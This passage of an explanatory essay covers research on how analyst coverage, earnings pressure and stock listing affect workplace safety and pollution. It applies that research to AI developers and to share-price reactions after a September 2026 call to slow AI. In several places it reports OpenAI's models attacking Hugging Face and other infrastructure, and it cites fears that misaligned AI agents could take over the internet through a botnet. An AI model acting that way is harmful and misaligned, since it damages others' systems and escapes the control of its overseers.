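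They also found signs of how analysts might have this effect. Companies covered by more analysts spent more on safety and were more likely to tie executives' pay to it. Their managers also discussed safety more on earnings calls. The effect was stronger for analysts based near the workplace, who can visit more easily, and in industries with weak unions. The version of *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* published in 2022 adds that it was stronger in companies with weak internal governance, so analysts seem to matter most where other oversight is weak.

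Toxic pollution is a useful second test because most of the people it harms are outside the company, and the harm may take years to appear. In *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Jing and colleagues compared emissions in the year before a brokerage exit with emissions in the year after. Companies that lost an analyst increased their emissions relative to matched companies by 0.361 on a logarithmic scale. Converted to an ordinary percentage, this is

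e^0.361 − 1 ≈ 0.43

or about 43%. That sounds alarming, but the increase came mainly from companies that had polluted little before, so the extra tonnage may have been modest. Emissions also rose relative to sales, which makes it unlikely that the companies were just producing more.

After the exits, analysts asked fewer environmental questions on earnings calls, and the companies spent less on environmental protection. Public pension funds and other long-term investors reduced their holdings, perhaps because a company with fewer analysts is harder to monitor. The estimate was larger for companies that started with fewer analysts. It was 0.527 for the third of affected companies with the lowest coverage, which averaged 4.5 analysts. For the third with the highest coverage, which averaged 17.4, it was 0.285 and statistically weak.

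### Listed and private companies

Listed companies draw attention from the press and regulators as well as analysts. Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, found fewer workplace injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones, and they attribute the difference to this added scrutiny. Reporters paid more attention to safety problems at listed companies. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones, which suggests that newspaper coverage had been restraining listed companies. Regulators also made more unscheduled inspections of listed companies and imposed larger penalties for violations.

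In Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours*, Liang explains that reporters and regulators cannot watch every company, so they concentrate on those that are more visible and disclose more. Private companies may therefore be less safe partly because they receive less scrutiny.

The online appendix to *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* gives average rates of 8.39 cases per 100 workers at listed companies and 9.10 at private ones, a gap of 0.71 cases, or about 8%. With controls for industry, state and year, the gap widened to 1.35 cases. It was 1.83 when Liang and colleagues compared the same workplaces under listed and private ownership. Another method, which tries to correct for differences in which companies choose to list, produced a gap of 5.68. That would mean listing prevents more than half of the injuries a private company would otherwise have, which is hard to believe. All four comparisons found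 lower rates at listed companies, so the direction of the result looks more reliable than its size.

Evidence from coal mining suggests the opposite. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) followed American mines that moved from private to listed ownership, either because a listed company bought them or because their owner went public. Safety violations that carried a low probability of an accident rose by nearly 57%, and deaths rose fourfold relative to the sample average. Gilje and Wittry found no sign that the listed owners took the most obvious risks. The mines also produced 13.2% more coal per hour of work, and violations increased most where productivity did.

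These effects appeared only in years when coal prices were falling. Shareholders then struggle to tell a bad manager from an unlucky one, so managers who want to keep their jobs have good reason to raise output. The study is limited because only 68 of its 1,411 parent companies were ever listed, and companies choose whether to list. However, the geology and much of the equipment stay the same when a mine changes hands, which strengthens the comparison.

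UCLA Anderson Review describes related research in which companies became safer after private equity firms bought them and took them off the stock market. The new owners don't face quarterly forecasts, and they want a clean safety record before they resell the company.

Liang and colleagues counted injuries, most of them fairly ordinary, in many industries. Gilje and Wittry looked at the conditions for rare disasters in one industry, mining. Listed companies may work harder to prevent the injuries that outsiders can count every year, yet take more chances with accidents that might not happen for a decade. The two studies cannot confirm this, because the OSHA records that Liang and colleagues used leave out mines.

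### How both can be true

Caskey and Ozel measured how close a company's earnings came to analysts' forecasts, while Bradley and colleagues measured how many analysts followed the company. A company can finish close to its forecast whether three analysts follow it or thirty. Bradley and colleagues also put both measures into one regression and found that injuries were still higher when a company met or just beat its forecast, and still lower when more analysts followed it.

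The table applies the main estimates to the company with 10,000 workers and 230 injuries a year.

| Change | Estimated effect | Injuries a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets or just beats its forecast | 5% to 15% more | 12 to 35 more | Caskey and Ozel |
| Debt rises by one standard deviation | 5.6% more | 13 more | Cohn and Wardlaw |
| Coverage rises from 25th to 75th percentile | 16.4% fewer | 38 fewer | Bradley and colleagues |
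| Loses an analyst through a brokerage exit | 33.2% more | 76 more | Bradley and colleagues |
| Listed instead of private (simple averages) | 7.9% fewer | 18 fewer | Liang and colleagues |

The estimate for losing an analyst looks too high. A brokerage exit appears to have twice the effect of moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of analyst coverage, even though an exit usually removes one analyst and the move normally adds several. The estimate is based on only 16 brokerage closures and mergers, so a few unusual events may account for much of it.

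Now suppose that the company gains analysts and also has a year in which it barely reaches its forecast. Using the 16.4% estimate for coverage and the 12% average for pressure, it would have

230 × 0.836 × 1.12 ≈ 215 injuries

which is still fewer than it started with. With the lowest estimate for coverage, about 4%, the result is

230 × 0.96 × 1.12 ≈ 247 injuries

and the company is worse off. The calculation is crude because it combines studies with different controls. It does suggest that the net effect of analysts on safety could go either way in a tight year, even if both hypotheses are correct.

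Oversight by the same people can also either improve safety or harm it. UCLA Anderson Review cites research by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, who found in 2020 that factories within easy reach of headquarters normally had fewer workplace violations than others, but had more when managers were under pressure to meet earnings forecasts. Presumably, that pressure leads visitors from headquarters to focus on output instead of safety.

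In *Gone with the wind*, Liu, Shen and colleagues found that Chinese companies under earnings pressure emitted more sulphur dioxide for their size, and that the effect was stronger where monitoring and enforcement were poor. Caskey and Ozel found a similar pattern with unions and insurance premiums. Managers who have to save money quickly will probably cut where the harm is hardest to see.

That may also explain why analysts can improve safety even though He and Tian found that analysts reduce patenting. An injury appears in the records for the year it happens, but there is no record of what an abandoned research project might have produced.

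### AI companies on the stock market

OSHA's injury rate works because everyone calculates it in the same way:

injury rate = (recordable cases ÷ hours worked) × 200,000

The last number is roughly the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. The rules define which injuries count, and employers must keep a log that inspectors can read. An analyst can therefore compare two factories, or one factory in different years.

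AI developers have not agreed on a numerator or denominator for this fraction. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models could count as one incident or as one for every system affected. It is also unclear whether to divide by users, models or hours of computing. Developers never learn of many harms, for example when someone follows bad medical advice from a chatbot and tells nobody. Analysts read company filings closely, but the filings leave out many AI incidents, and more analysts will not help much if none of them can see the harm.

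Toxic emissions are a closer parallel than injuries, because AI can also harm outsiders long after the decision that caused the harm. American law requires factories to report what they release, so analysts can measure the hazard without waiting for anyone to fall ill. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably safety test results, such as OpenAI's figures on how often its models attacked surrounding infrastructure. But OpenAI chose the test and published the results voluntarily, and analysts have no matching figures from Anthropic or Google to compare them with.

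The coal mines may be the most relevant case for the rarest and worst AI harms. Violations there increased in the category that seldom leads to an accident, even though federal inspectors were visiting. An AI developer that skips a test for an unlikely but catastrophic failure will nearly always get away with it. Its results will look better for several years, and investors may well conclude that it is well managed.

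Caskey and Ozel studied earnings per share, but Anthropic's growth investors may watch revenue more closely. A company can reach a revenue target by releasing a model before the end of the quarter, which would put testing time at risk. The workload finding is relevant because people who test models against a deadline can make mistakes in much the same way as people who run machines against one.

Listing can also help protect safety. Anthropic's record share sale should make it less likely to cut safety for lack of money, the danger Cohn and Wardlaw describe. OpenAI is still private and is raising less than it had hoped, so it faces more of that danger but less pressure from quarterly forecasts.

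Extra publicity will probably matter less than it did in the study by Liang and colleagues. The private companies in that study mostly received little public attention, but reporters examined OpenAI's training pause in detail when the company had no listed shares. Going public cannot add much press attention for such a company, but it can add analysts, and the pollution results suggest that analysts matter most when a company has few of them. Anthropic's first five analysts put it close to the average of 4.5 analysts in the group of companies where losing one did the most harm.

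Repeating Caskey and Ozel's test on AI companies will take years of results and forecasts, and researchers would first have to agree on what to count. Earnings calls will offer evidence sooner. Bradley and colleagues found more discussion of safety on calls when more analysts followed a company, and companies that lost an analyst faced fewer environmental questions. If analysts ask Anthropic's executives only about revenue and computing costs, they will add pressure without much monitoring.

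## Share prices and analyst notes after the September 2026 call to slow AI

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, and within nine hours the leaders of SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed. When stock markets opened on Monday, shares in chipmakers and other AI suppliers fell around the world. This is probably the most direct test so far of how investors react to caution in AI, but it is hard to interpret because other bad news arrived the same day and most of the losses were at companies that hadn't joined the call. There is little sign that the fall in prices made the AI companies back down.

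### The essay and its endorsements

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a more capable group of AI agents, if equally misaligned, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. It might use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

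The essay, whose title echoes an open letter that AI company employees signed in July, proposes three steps. Every frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that by 2026 an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

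Anthropic could take only one step alone, giving evaluators access, and it committed to that immediately. The rest of the plan was a request to rivals and governments. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is plausible, since no developer loses customers to a rival if all of them slow down equally. The developers might therefore lose little by slowing down together, but a supplier to all of them could lose a lot.

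*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay was published at 10 a.m. in New York. About an hour later SpaceX's Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed work.

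Altman also promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. On the same day, Fortune released the interview in which he ruled out a 2026 stock market listing for OpenAI. Investors had both pieces of news before Monday.

### The falls on Monday

Asian markets opened first. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7% in Tokyo, according to the Associated Press report *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). The South Korean memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Samsung also fell, and European chip companies followed. During the American trading day, the memory-chip maker Micron was down about 7%, according to CNBC figures cited in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026).

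Some American shares recovered a little before the close. Micron finished about 5% lower, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). The article also gives SoftBank's loss as 13%, which is harder to explain because the Associated Press and CNBC both put it between 10% and 11%.

Shares in several of the biggest chip buyers rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported gains that morning for Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the "hyperscalers", the companies that build the largest data centres.

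| Company | Main link to AI | Change on 14 September | Time of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | Close | Choe |
| Nokia | Network equipment | About −8% | Early trading | Sunil |
| Infineon | Chips | More than −7% | Early trading | Sunil |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | More than −6% | Close | Sunil |
| ASML | Chipmaking equipment | −6% | End-of-day report | The News International |
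| Micron | Memory chips | About −5% | End-of-day report | The News International |
| Samsung | Memory chips | More than −4% | Close | Sunil |
| AMD | AI chips | −4% | End-of-day report | The News International |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% | Close | Choe |
| SpaceX | AI developer | −2% | Close | Choe |
| Amazon | Data centres | About −1.6% | Morning | Roytburg |
| Meta | AI developer, data centres | About +1.4% | Morning | Roytburg |
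| Microsoft | Data centres | +1.6% | Morning | Roytburg |
| Alphabet | AI developer, data centres | Almost +2% | Morning | Roytburg |

The wider American market barely moved. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, lost 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), and more of its shares rose than fell.

### Nvidia's abnormal return

An event study is easier here than for OpenAI's August pause, because the date is clear. The essay appeared while markets were closed, so investors could first react to it on Monday. Suppose that Nvidia usually moves twice as far as the market, so that b is 2, and that a is zero. Both values are assumptions. With the S&P 500 as the market, Nvidia's abnormal return was

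AR = −3.4% − (0 + 2 × −0.48%) = −2.44%

The choice of b makes little difference because the market moved so little. The abnormal return is −2.92% with a b of 1 and −2.68% with a b of 1.5.

A subtler problem is that Nvidia is a large part of the S&P 500, and it pulled the index down more than any other company that day. If Nvidia made up 7% of the index, for example, it would account for 0.24 percentage points of the index's 0.48% fall. The other companies would then have fallen by about 0.26% on average, and Nvidia's abnormal return would be closer to −2.9%.

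Nvidia's share price is volatile, so researchers would next check whether a move of this size is unusual. If its abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a day, again an assumption, a move of at least 2.44% in either direction would happen on more than one trading day in five, so Nvidia's fall alone is not statistically significant. Other chip companies' shares fell at the same time, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But chip shares usually move together, so these falls are weaker evidence than the same number of independent falls would be.

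The abnormal return also depends on whether investors believed the companies. Suppose a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 25%, and investors thought there was a 10% chance of one. The share price should then fall by 0.10 × 25% = 2.5%, almost the same as in the first calculation. A modest fall could therefore mean that investors thought a slowdown would do Nvidia little harm, or that they thought it would do great harm but was unlikely to happen.

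### What investors feared

Investors might have sold because they expected slower growth in AI, because Amodei had persuaded them that AI was dangerous, or because they expected new laws. All of these would lower a share price, and the price alone can't show which one did. A simple formula for the value of a share shows why:

price = D ÷ (r − g)

Here D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return investors demand, and g is the yearly growth they expect in the dividend. With a dividend of $4, a demanded return of 9% and expected growth of 5%, the share is worth $100. If investors lower their growth forecast to 4.86%, its value falls 3.4%, to about $96.60. It falls by the same amount if they keep the forecast but demand a return of 9.14% because AI now seems riskier. New laws could change either the growth forecast or the demanded return.

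Comparing companies' share prices is more informative. A botnet that took over the internet would presumably hurt Meta and Microsoft badly, yet both were up on Monday morning. Choe reports that software companies rose too, with Intuit up 5.5%, Autodesk 7.8% and Adobe 5.3%, and notes that several software shares had dropped earlier over worries that AI-powered competitors would undercut them. Slower AI progress would give these companies more time. It would also let the hyperscalers spend less on chips, which would explain why their shares rose while Nvidia's fell.

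The pattern therefore fits a fear of slower spending much better than a fear of catastrophe. It can't show whether the feared slowdown was voluntary or imposed by governments, since chipmakers would lose orders either way.

Other news makes even this conclusion less certain. Oil had approached $110 a barrel that morning as fighting in the Middle East reduced supply. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its own rate on Wednesday. Higher interest rates tend to hurt shares whose value depends on profits far in the future, including those of many AI companies. AI shares had also been falling for some time because investors thought they had become too expensive.

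The next day, Tuesday, the S&P 500 fell 0.52%, slightly more than on Monday, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributed the losses to the expected rate rise. The call to slow AI affected the market as a whole about as much as an ordinary worry about interest rates.

The fall in SoftBank's shares is the hardest to interpret because it could have two causes. SoftBank's investment in OpenAI would lose value if AI development slowed, and the delayed listing meant SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell any of its stake to the public. Altman had linked the two by giving safety work as his reason for keeping OpenAI private.

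### What analysts expected

On Sunday, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) reported the earliest forecasts. Market watchers expected chip shares to fall at first but thought the long-term effect would be small, because demand for chips, energy and computing power exceeded supply. When customers are queuing for chips, one of them can postpone an order without reducing the chipmaker's sales.

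Dan Ives, a technology analyst, was also relaxed, but for a different reason. On Monday he argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and he noted that Chinese companies were not slowing. On this view, chipmakers would keep their sales and the companies that slowed down would lose their lead.

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson thought chipmakers faced more danger. He told Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, the hyperscalers would "all stop building data centers" and collect the profits from those they already had. Their cash flow would rise, as Amazon's did when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic. Nvidia and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, would lose sales.

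But Luria didn't expect this soon, because he doubted the slowdown was real. The companies hadn't announced a halt to training, and he thought either all of them would slow down or none would.

By late October some forecasters thought limits on AI could be good for investors. Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, quotes a note by the market strategist Ed Yardeni, who called constraints on AI investment "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". He argued that companies will waste less money if it is harder to raise. The research firm Oxford Economics said that building data centres more slowly would ease inflation and take some pressure off interest rates.

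Neither was really defending caution about AI. The constraints Yardeni had in mind were scarce capital, electricity shortages and political opposition to data centres. A developer could still use his argument to defend a safety delay, since a delay also slows spending, but Yardeni didn't say investors should welcome one.

The most pessimistic forecast came in November from Skanda Amarnath, an economic policy researcher. He said AI investment tends to be "on or off", so if companies began to cut it, they might cut it very suddenly. He was describing what a downturn would look like if one came, and still called the current period a boom. *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished* (Thoelcke, 2026) contrasts his view with that of Timna Tanners, a Wells Fargo analyst of metals and mining companies, who thought companies couldn't easily change spending already under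 way, so the real test would come in 2028. The television host Jim Cramer considered Nvidia a bargain.

Spending plans supported the optimists. In late October, forecasters still expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. The companies would hardly have kept plans on that scale if the September call had persuaded them that AI was about to slow down.

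These forecasts also differ from the ratings that Benner and Ranganathan studied, which covered the companies making the strategic choice. In September 2026 analysts had no Anthropic or OpenAI shares to downgrade, so they wrote mostly about those companies' suppliers and customers.

### The sell-off in October and November

AI shares fell much further later in the autumn, but the timing makes it unlikely that Amodei's essay directly caused this. Nvidia lost 20.8% in the month to early November, including 11.3% in the last week, so this fall began about three weeks after the essay. Investors might have taken a few days to absorb the news, but they shouldn't have needed weeks, since the essay was on front pages within hours.

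The late October losses followed company results. On 29 October Alphabet fell about 12%, its worst day on record, after reporting that its cash flow had become more negative and that it would keep spending heavily. In the same week Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, SpaceX borrowed $40 billion and Microsoft borrowed $25 billion. Investors began to doubt that AI would earn enough to justify these sums.

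Alphabet's shares rose on a day in September when investors thought it might build less, and fell sharply in October partly because it planned to build so much. Its shareholders seem to have worried more about overspending than about restraint, which is nearly the opposite of what a cautious company might fear.

Politics became a bigger influence on share prices after the midterm elections, and chip and AI shares fell sharply on 5 November. Eric Weiner, a senior editor at Bloomberg, said that companies building data centres had given their money to Republicans, which left newly Democratic states free to refuse them. He thought investors had been counting on huge growth and now expected much less.

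The September call could have contributed here, because Amodei had asked for government action and legislators were already under pressure to respond to warnings about AI. But local opposition to data centres was strong before the essay, and voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats. The call may have affected prices indirectly, but that effect is probably impossible to measure.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November, the day before AI shares fell heavily. SoftBank lost 14.5%, more than in September, while Samsung fell 7% and SK Hynix 5.9%. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026), a Dow Jones report, lists high financing costs, excessive spending and possible legislation among investors' worries.

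The "slowdown" in that headline refers to spending on data centres. Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies wrote that investors feared the spending boom had peaked, although there was no compelling evidence of it yet. They were particularly worried that Nvidia would stop financing the smaller companies that buy its chips. The report doesn't mention Amodei's call.

Before trading opened that Friday, Anthropic's shares had dropped more than 6.5% to about $90.80. Reports that Apple was developing a competing AI agent added to the pressure. In one of the first critical notes on the company, Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research wrote that Anthropic needed "much higher growth rates" to justify its valuation.

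### Who bore the loss

The people who called for a slowdown in September were mostly not the ones who lost money on it. Anthropic and OpenAI were not publicly traded. SpaceX shares fell 2%, but Alphabet, where Hassabis is chief scientist, was up that morning. Shareholders of SoftBank and the chip companies had the clearest losses, and they had no vote on what Anthropic did.

Losses at SoftBank and Nvidia could still reduce funding for AI companies. If SoftBank's shares fall, it may struggle to raise money for further investment in OpenAI. Nvidia both supplies AI companies and invests in them. On 13 September, the American Bazaar reported in a headline that Nvidia was considering putting $10 billion into Anthropic's share offering. A chipmaker that expects lower sales has less money to invest in its customers and more reason to ask them not to slow down.

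OpenAI cut its fundraising target later in the autumn because investors were less interested than it had hoped. A cut would be expected if the losses had spread to OpenAI, but it is weak evidence that the September call was responsible, because by December investors had also seen two months of heavy spending, rising borrowing costs and a change of power in Washington and several states.

Falling share prices are less likely to affect developers through chip supply. A lower share price doesn't stop Nvidia from making chips, and if nervous customers order fewer, others may get them sooner or for less, which could even help a cautious developer. Wood expected the loss of the most speculative buyers to lower the price of computing power for everyone else.

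The offering price matters most to Anthropic. The company raised $81.3 billion, so selling the same number of shares at a 5% higher price would have raised about $4 billion more. Nobody can tell whether the call for a slowdown lowered the price, but the call didn't prevent the largest share offering on record. Even after Friday's early fall, the shares were about 9% above the offering price.

Anthropic's spending commitments may be a more lasting source of pressure. Morningstar reports that they total $900.9 billion, with about half due within five years. That is roughly $90 billion a year, more than the whole share offering raised. Anthropic needs its revenue to grow quickly to meet these bills, and a long delay to a model could leave it short of money even if no shareholders complained. It could renegotiate some of the contracts, but its suppliers would have to agree.

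### Trump's rejection and what remained of the promise

President Donald Trump opposed the call from the start. Over the weekend he played down the need for his administration to restrain AI and said he worried about losing America's lead over China. On Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He also claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. According to The News International, he later told an AI conference that the danger was "a hoax".

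The president's rejection damaged the plan, but it did not affect what the companies had promised to do alone. Amodei had written that some kinds of coordination between developers were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A treaty with China would depend even more on the president's support. The companies could give outside evaluators access without his permission, and Anthropic and OpenAI both signed agreements with evaluators that autumn.

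Trump's response also makes the share prices harder to interpret. Investors knew before Monday's trading that the White House was unenthusiastic about the plan, so any fear of regulation reflected in Monday's prices was smaller than it would have been if the president had supported it.

The other possible weakening, the explanation that pacing doesn't mean stopping, was already in Amodei's essay before any market reaction. He wrote that pacing did not mean "halting model training or technical progress", only taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. Altman endorsed the essay, although he sounded stricter when he told Fortune that safety standards were "not at a place" to push AI capabilities much further. Investors who took the endorsements as a promise to stop had misread them, and neither man gave up a commitment by ruling out a halt.

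But the promise was vague enough that the companies could keep it without sacrificing much. Amodei said progress would "still seem fast", and the essay's three steps didn't specify a rate of improvement or a length of delay. OpenAI's August pause was easier to judge because it had a condition for restarting. David Sacks, a former Trump official, immediately challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their call was just an attempt to have rules written in their favour.

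Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but argues that Amodei shouldn't be the one to control its speed. He notes that in September Anthropic was preparing to sell shares by telling investors about a $30 trillion market, and that it was winning the race, which gave it an obvious interest in persuading everyone to slow down.

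That interest doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. He also had a reason to keep quiet, since buyers of Anthropic's shares were paying for growth. Yet in November, the month of the offering, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. Outsiders can now check whether evaluators are working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they can't tell whether either company has slowed down without knowing how fast it had planned to go.

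## Whether investors put a price on AI safety risks

Investors see the cost of a cautious decision almost at once, as a later release or lower revenue, but the benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. If they had already valued the company lower because of the risk of that accident, a delay that reduces the risk should restore some of the lost value. Investors who had ignored the risk will see only the cost of the delay. There is some evidence that investors price AI risks to the companies they own, but very little that they price the harm a developer might do to everyone else.

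### A delay that shareholders would reject

Suppose a finished model has a 2% chance of causing an accident with $200 billion of damage, and three more months of testing would cut the chance to 1%. The delay costs the developer $500 million in profit and costs its customers $300 million, because they have to wait for something useful. The expected damage it prevents is

0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion

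which is more than twice the combined cost, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But suppose the developer would pay for only $10 billion of the damage, through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Its shareholders then gain

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

and lose $500 million. They would come out ahead only if the company had to bear at least $50 billion, a quarter of the damage.

The shareholders in this example know the risk exactly, so publishing more safety tests wouldn't change their minds. Better information helps only if the company would bear enough of the damage and investors have underestimated the risk.

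In finance, a risk is "priced" if investors demand a higher expected return for bearing it. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies loses little when one of them is sued. That investor will pay less for the company's shares to allow for the expected cost, but has no reason to demand an extra return as well. Investors should demand an extra return mainly for risks that hit many companies at once. A study can therefore find that a risk isn't priced in this sense even though investors have allowed for its cost.

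### AI risks in the news

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used newspaper coverage to look for this extra return. Out of 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025, Shen kept the 7,787 that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk. Shen then used a statistical method to group words that tend to appear together in these articles into 18 topics. After reviewing 20 leading articles on each topic, Shen dropped four topics that had little to do with harm from AI.

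Shen then compared the vocabulary of the other 14 topics with the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which divides AI risks into seven domains. Four domains matched at least one topic: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Shen built a daily index of coverage for each domain and used the unexpected part of each day's change as the risk factor.

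Shen then estimated how strongly each American share moved with each factor, sorted the shares into five groups by this exposure every month, and compared the groups' returns in the following month. After adjusting for other known influences on returns, Shen found that the group most exposed to the misinformation factor beat the least exposed by 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or about 6% to 7% a year. The other three factors had no reliable effect. A second method, which estimates the return per unit of exposure, gave the same result in all 30 versions Shen tried.

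The evidence is weaker than that consistency suggests. Before the adjustments, the monthly gap was 0.43% and not statistically significant. The difference in exposure between the top and bottom groups also shrank by about 95% in the month after sorting, so much of it was probably noise.

The name "misinformation" is also misleading, because the factor came from a single topic whose articles were mostly about elections, government policy and AI regulation. It peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, a White House order on AI and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen treats a rise in the factor as good news because it tends to mean clearer rules. Investors want compensation for holding shares that do well when the rules become clearer, since those shares do badly when the rules are uncertain. If this is right, investors are pricing uncertainty about regulation,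 and they have little reason to reward a developer's caution unless it makes future rules easier to predict.

Shen's study didn't test whether investors price "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", the domain closest to the reasons for OpenAI's pauses. None of the 14 topics matched the domain's definitions closely enough for it to become a factor, even though the sample included an article on fears of human extinction and one on a Microsoft chatbot's "unhinged" answers. Shen expected that investors wouldn't price this domain, because most technical failures so far have affected only particular systems and users. That reasoning would not apply to the botnet that Amodei described in September, which could hurt nearly every listed company at once.

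### Companies that use AI

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 offers better evidence that investors care about some AI risks. *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026) compares American companies with good and poor ESG ratings, which score how well a company handles environmental, social and governance risks. Over about two weeks around the release, the worst-rated fifth had an average abnormal return of −2.9% and the best-rated fifth about +1.0%. The link between ratings and returns was stronger among companies more exposed to AI and came from the social part of the ratings, especially data privacy and security.

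Investors might have expected lower profits from the poorly rated companies or demanded a higher return for holding them. Analysts' earnings forecasts for the two groups didn't diverge over any horizon. But options that pay out when a share price collapses became relatively more expensive for the poorly rated companies, which suggests that investors feared rare disasters. Earnings forecasts are unlikely to reflect such a fear, since a small chance of disaster hardly changes the profit an analyst thinks most likely.

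Ceccarelli and Wang also report that among companies highly exposed to AI, the worst-rated outperformed the best-rated by about 55% over 2023 and 2024, which they interpret as compensation for bearing the risk. The gap is far too large for the original fall in price to explain. With the dividend formula and figures used earlier for the September falls, a 4% fall in price corresponds to investors demanding only about 0.17 percentage points more return a year. Most of the gap probably had other causes, and the whole group contained just 211 companies. Ceccarelli and Wang put little weight on the size of the gap and don't claim to have found a new priced risk.

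The paper found a similar but smaller effect when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023. It treats the removal as news about AI safety, but it was also news that a major AI supplier might collapse, which would worry its business customers for reasons unrelated to safety.

The main limit here is that Ceccarelli and Wang left out technology companies so that they could study firms that use AI instead of firms that build it. They also measured risks to those firms, such as data breaches. Their results suggest that investors can price an AI risk when it threatens a company they own, but the study did not directly test how investors respond when a developer delays a model to protect people outside the company.

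### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must describe their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) found that 47% of annual reports from companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market mentioned an AI risk in 2025.

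The American rule uses financial materiality, under which a company reports only what could affect its value to investors. Under impact materiality, sometimes called social materiality, a company would also report harm to other people, even if that harm never cost the company any money.

Allmendinger and colleagues examined how much harm the American rule leaves out. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into the same 24 types of risk. A company involved had filed both before and after 1,901 of the incidents. In half of these, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk at either point.

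In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned of that type of harm in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet did not mention this type of risk in its filings before or afterwards.

Overall, filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false answers, security flaws and driver-assistance crashes. They covered only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, which include disinformation and concentration of power. Coverage of some harms has improved greatly, as the table shows.

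| Kind of harm | Incidents of a type never disclosed, earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Allmendinger and colleagues think the explanation is whether the people harmed can penalize the company. People who suffer discrimination can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere, whereas disinformation harms the public at large and rarely gives anyone grounds to sue. Even when companies did disclose a safety risk, they mostly described it as a danger to themselves. For 245 of 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety and failures, the relevant passages mentioned no harm to anyone else.

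These figures probably overstate how much companies disclose, because a vague warning about the right type of risk counts as disclosure. But an undisclosed risk may be too small to matter to a huge company. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of 150 incidents. The study couldn't observe what incidents cost, so it can't distinguish harms that cost a company nothing from costs that the company didn't disclose. It also excluded private developers, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

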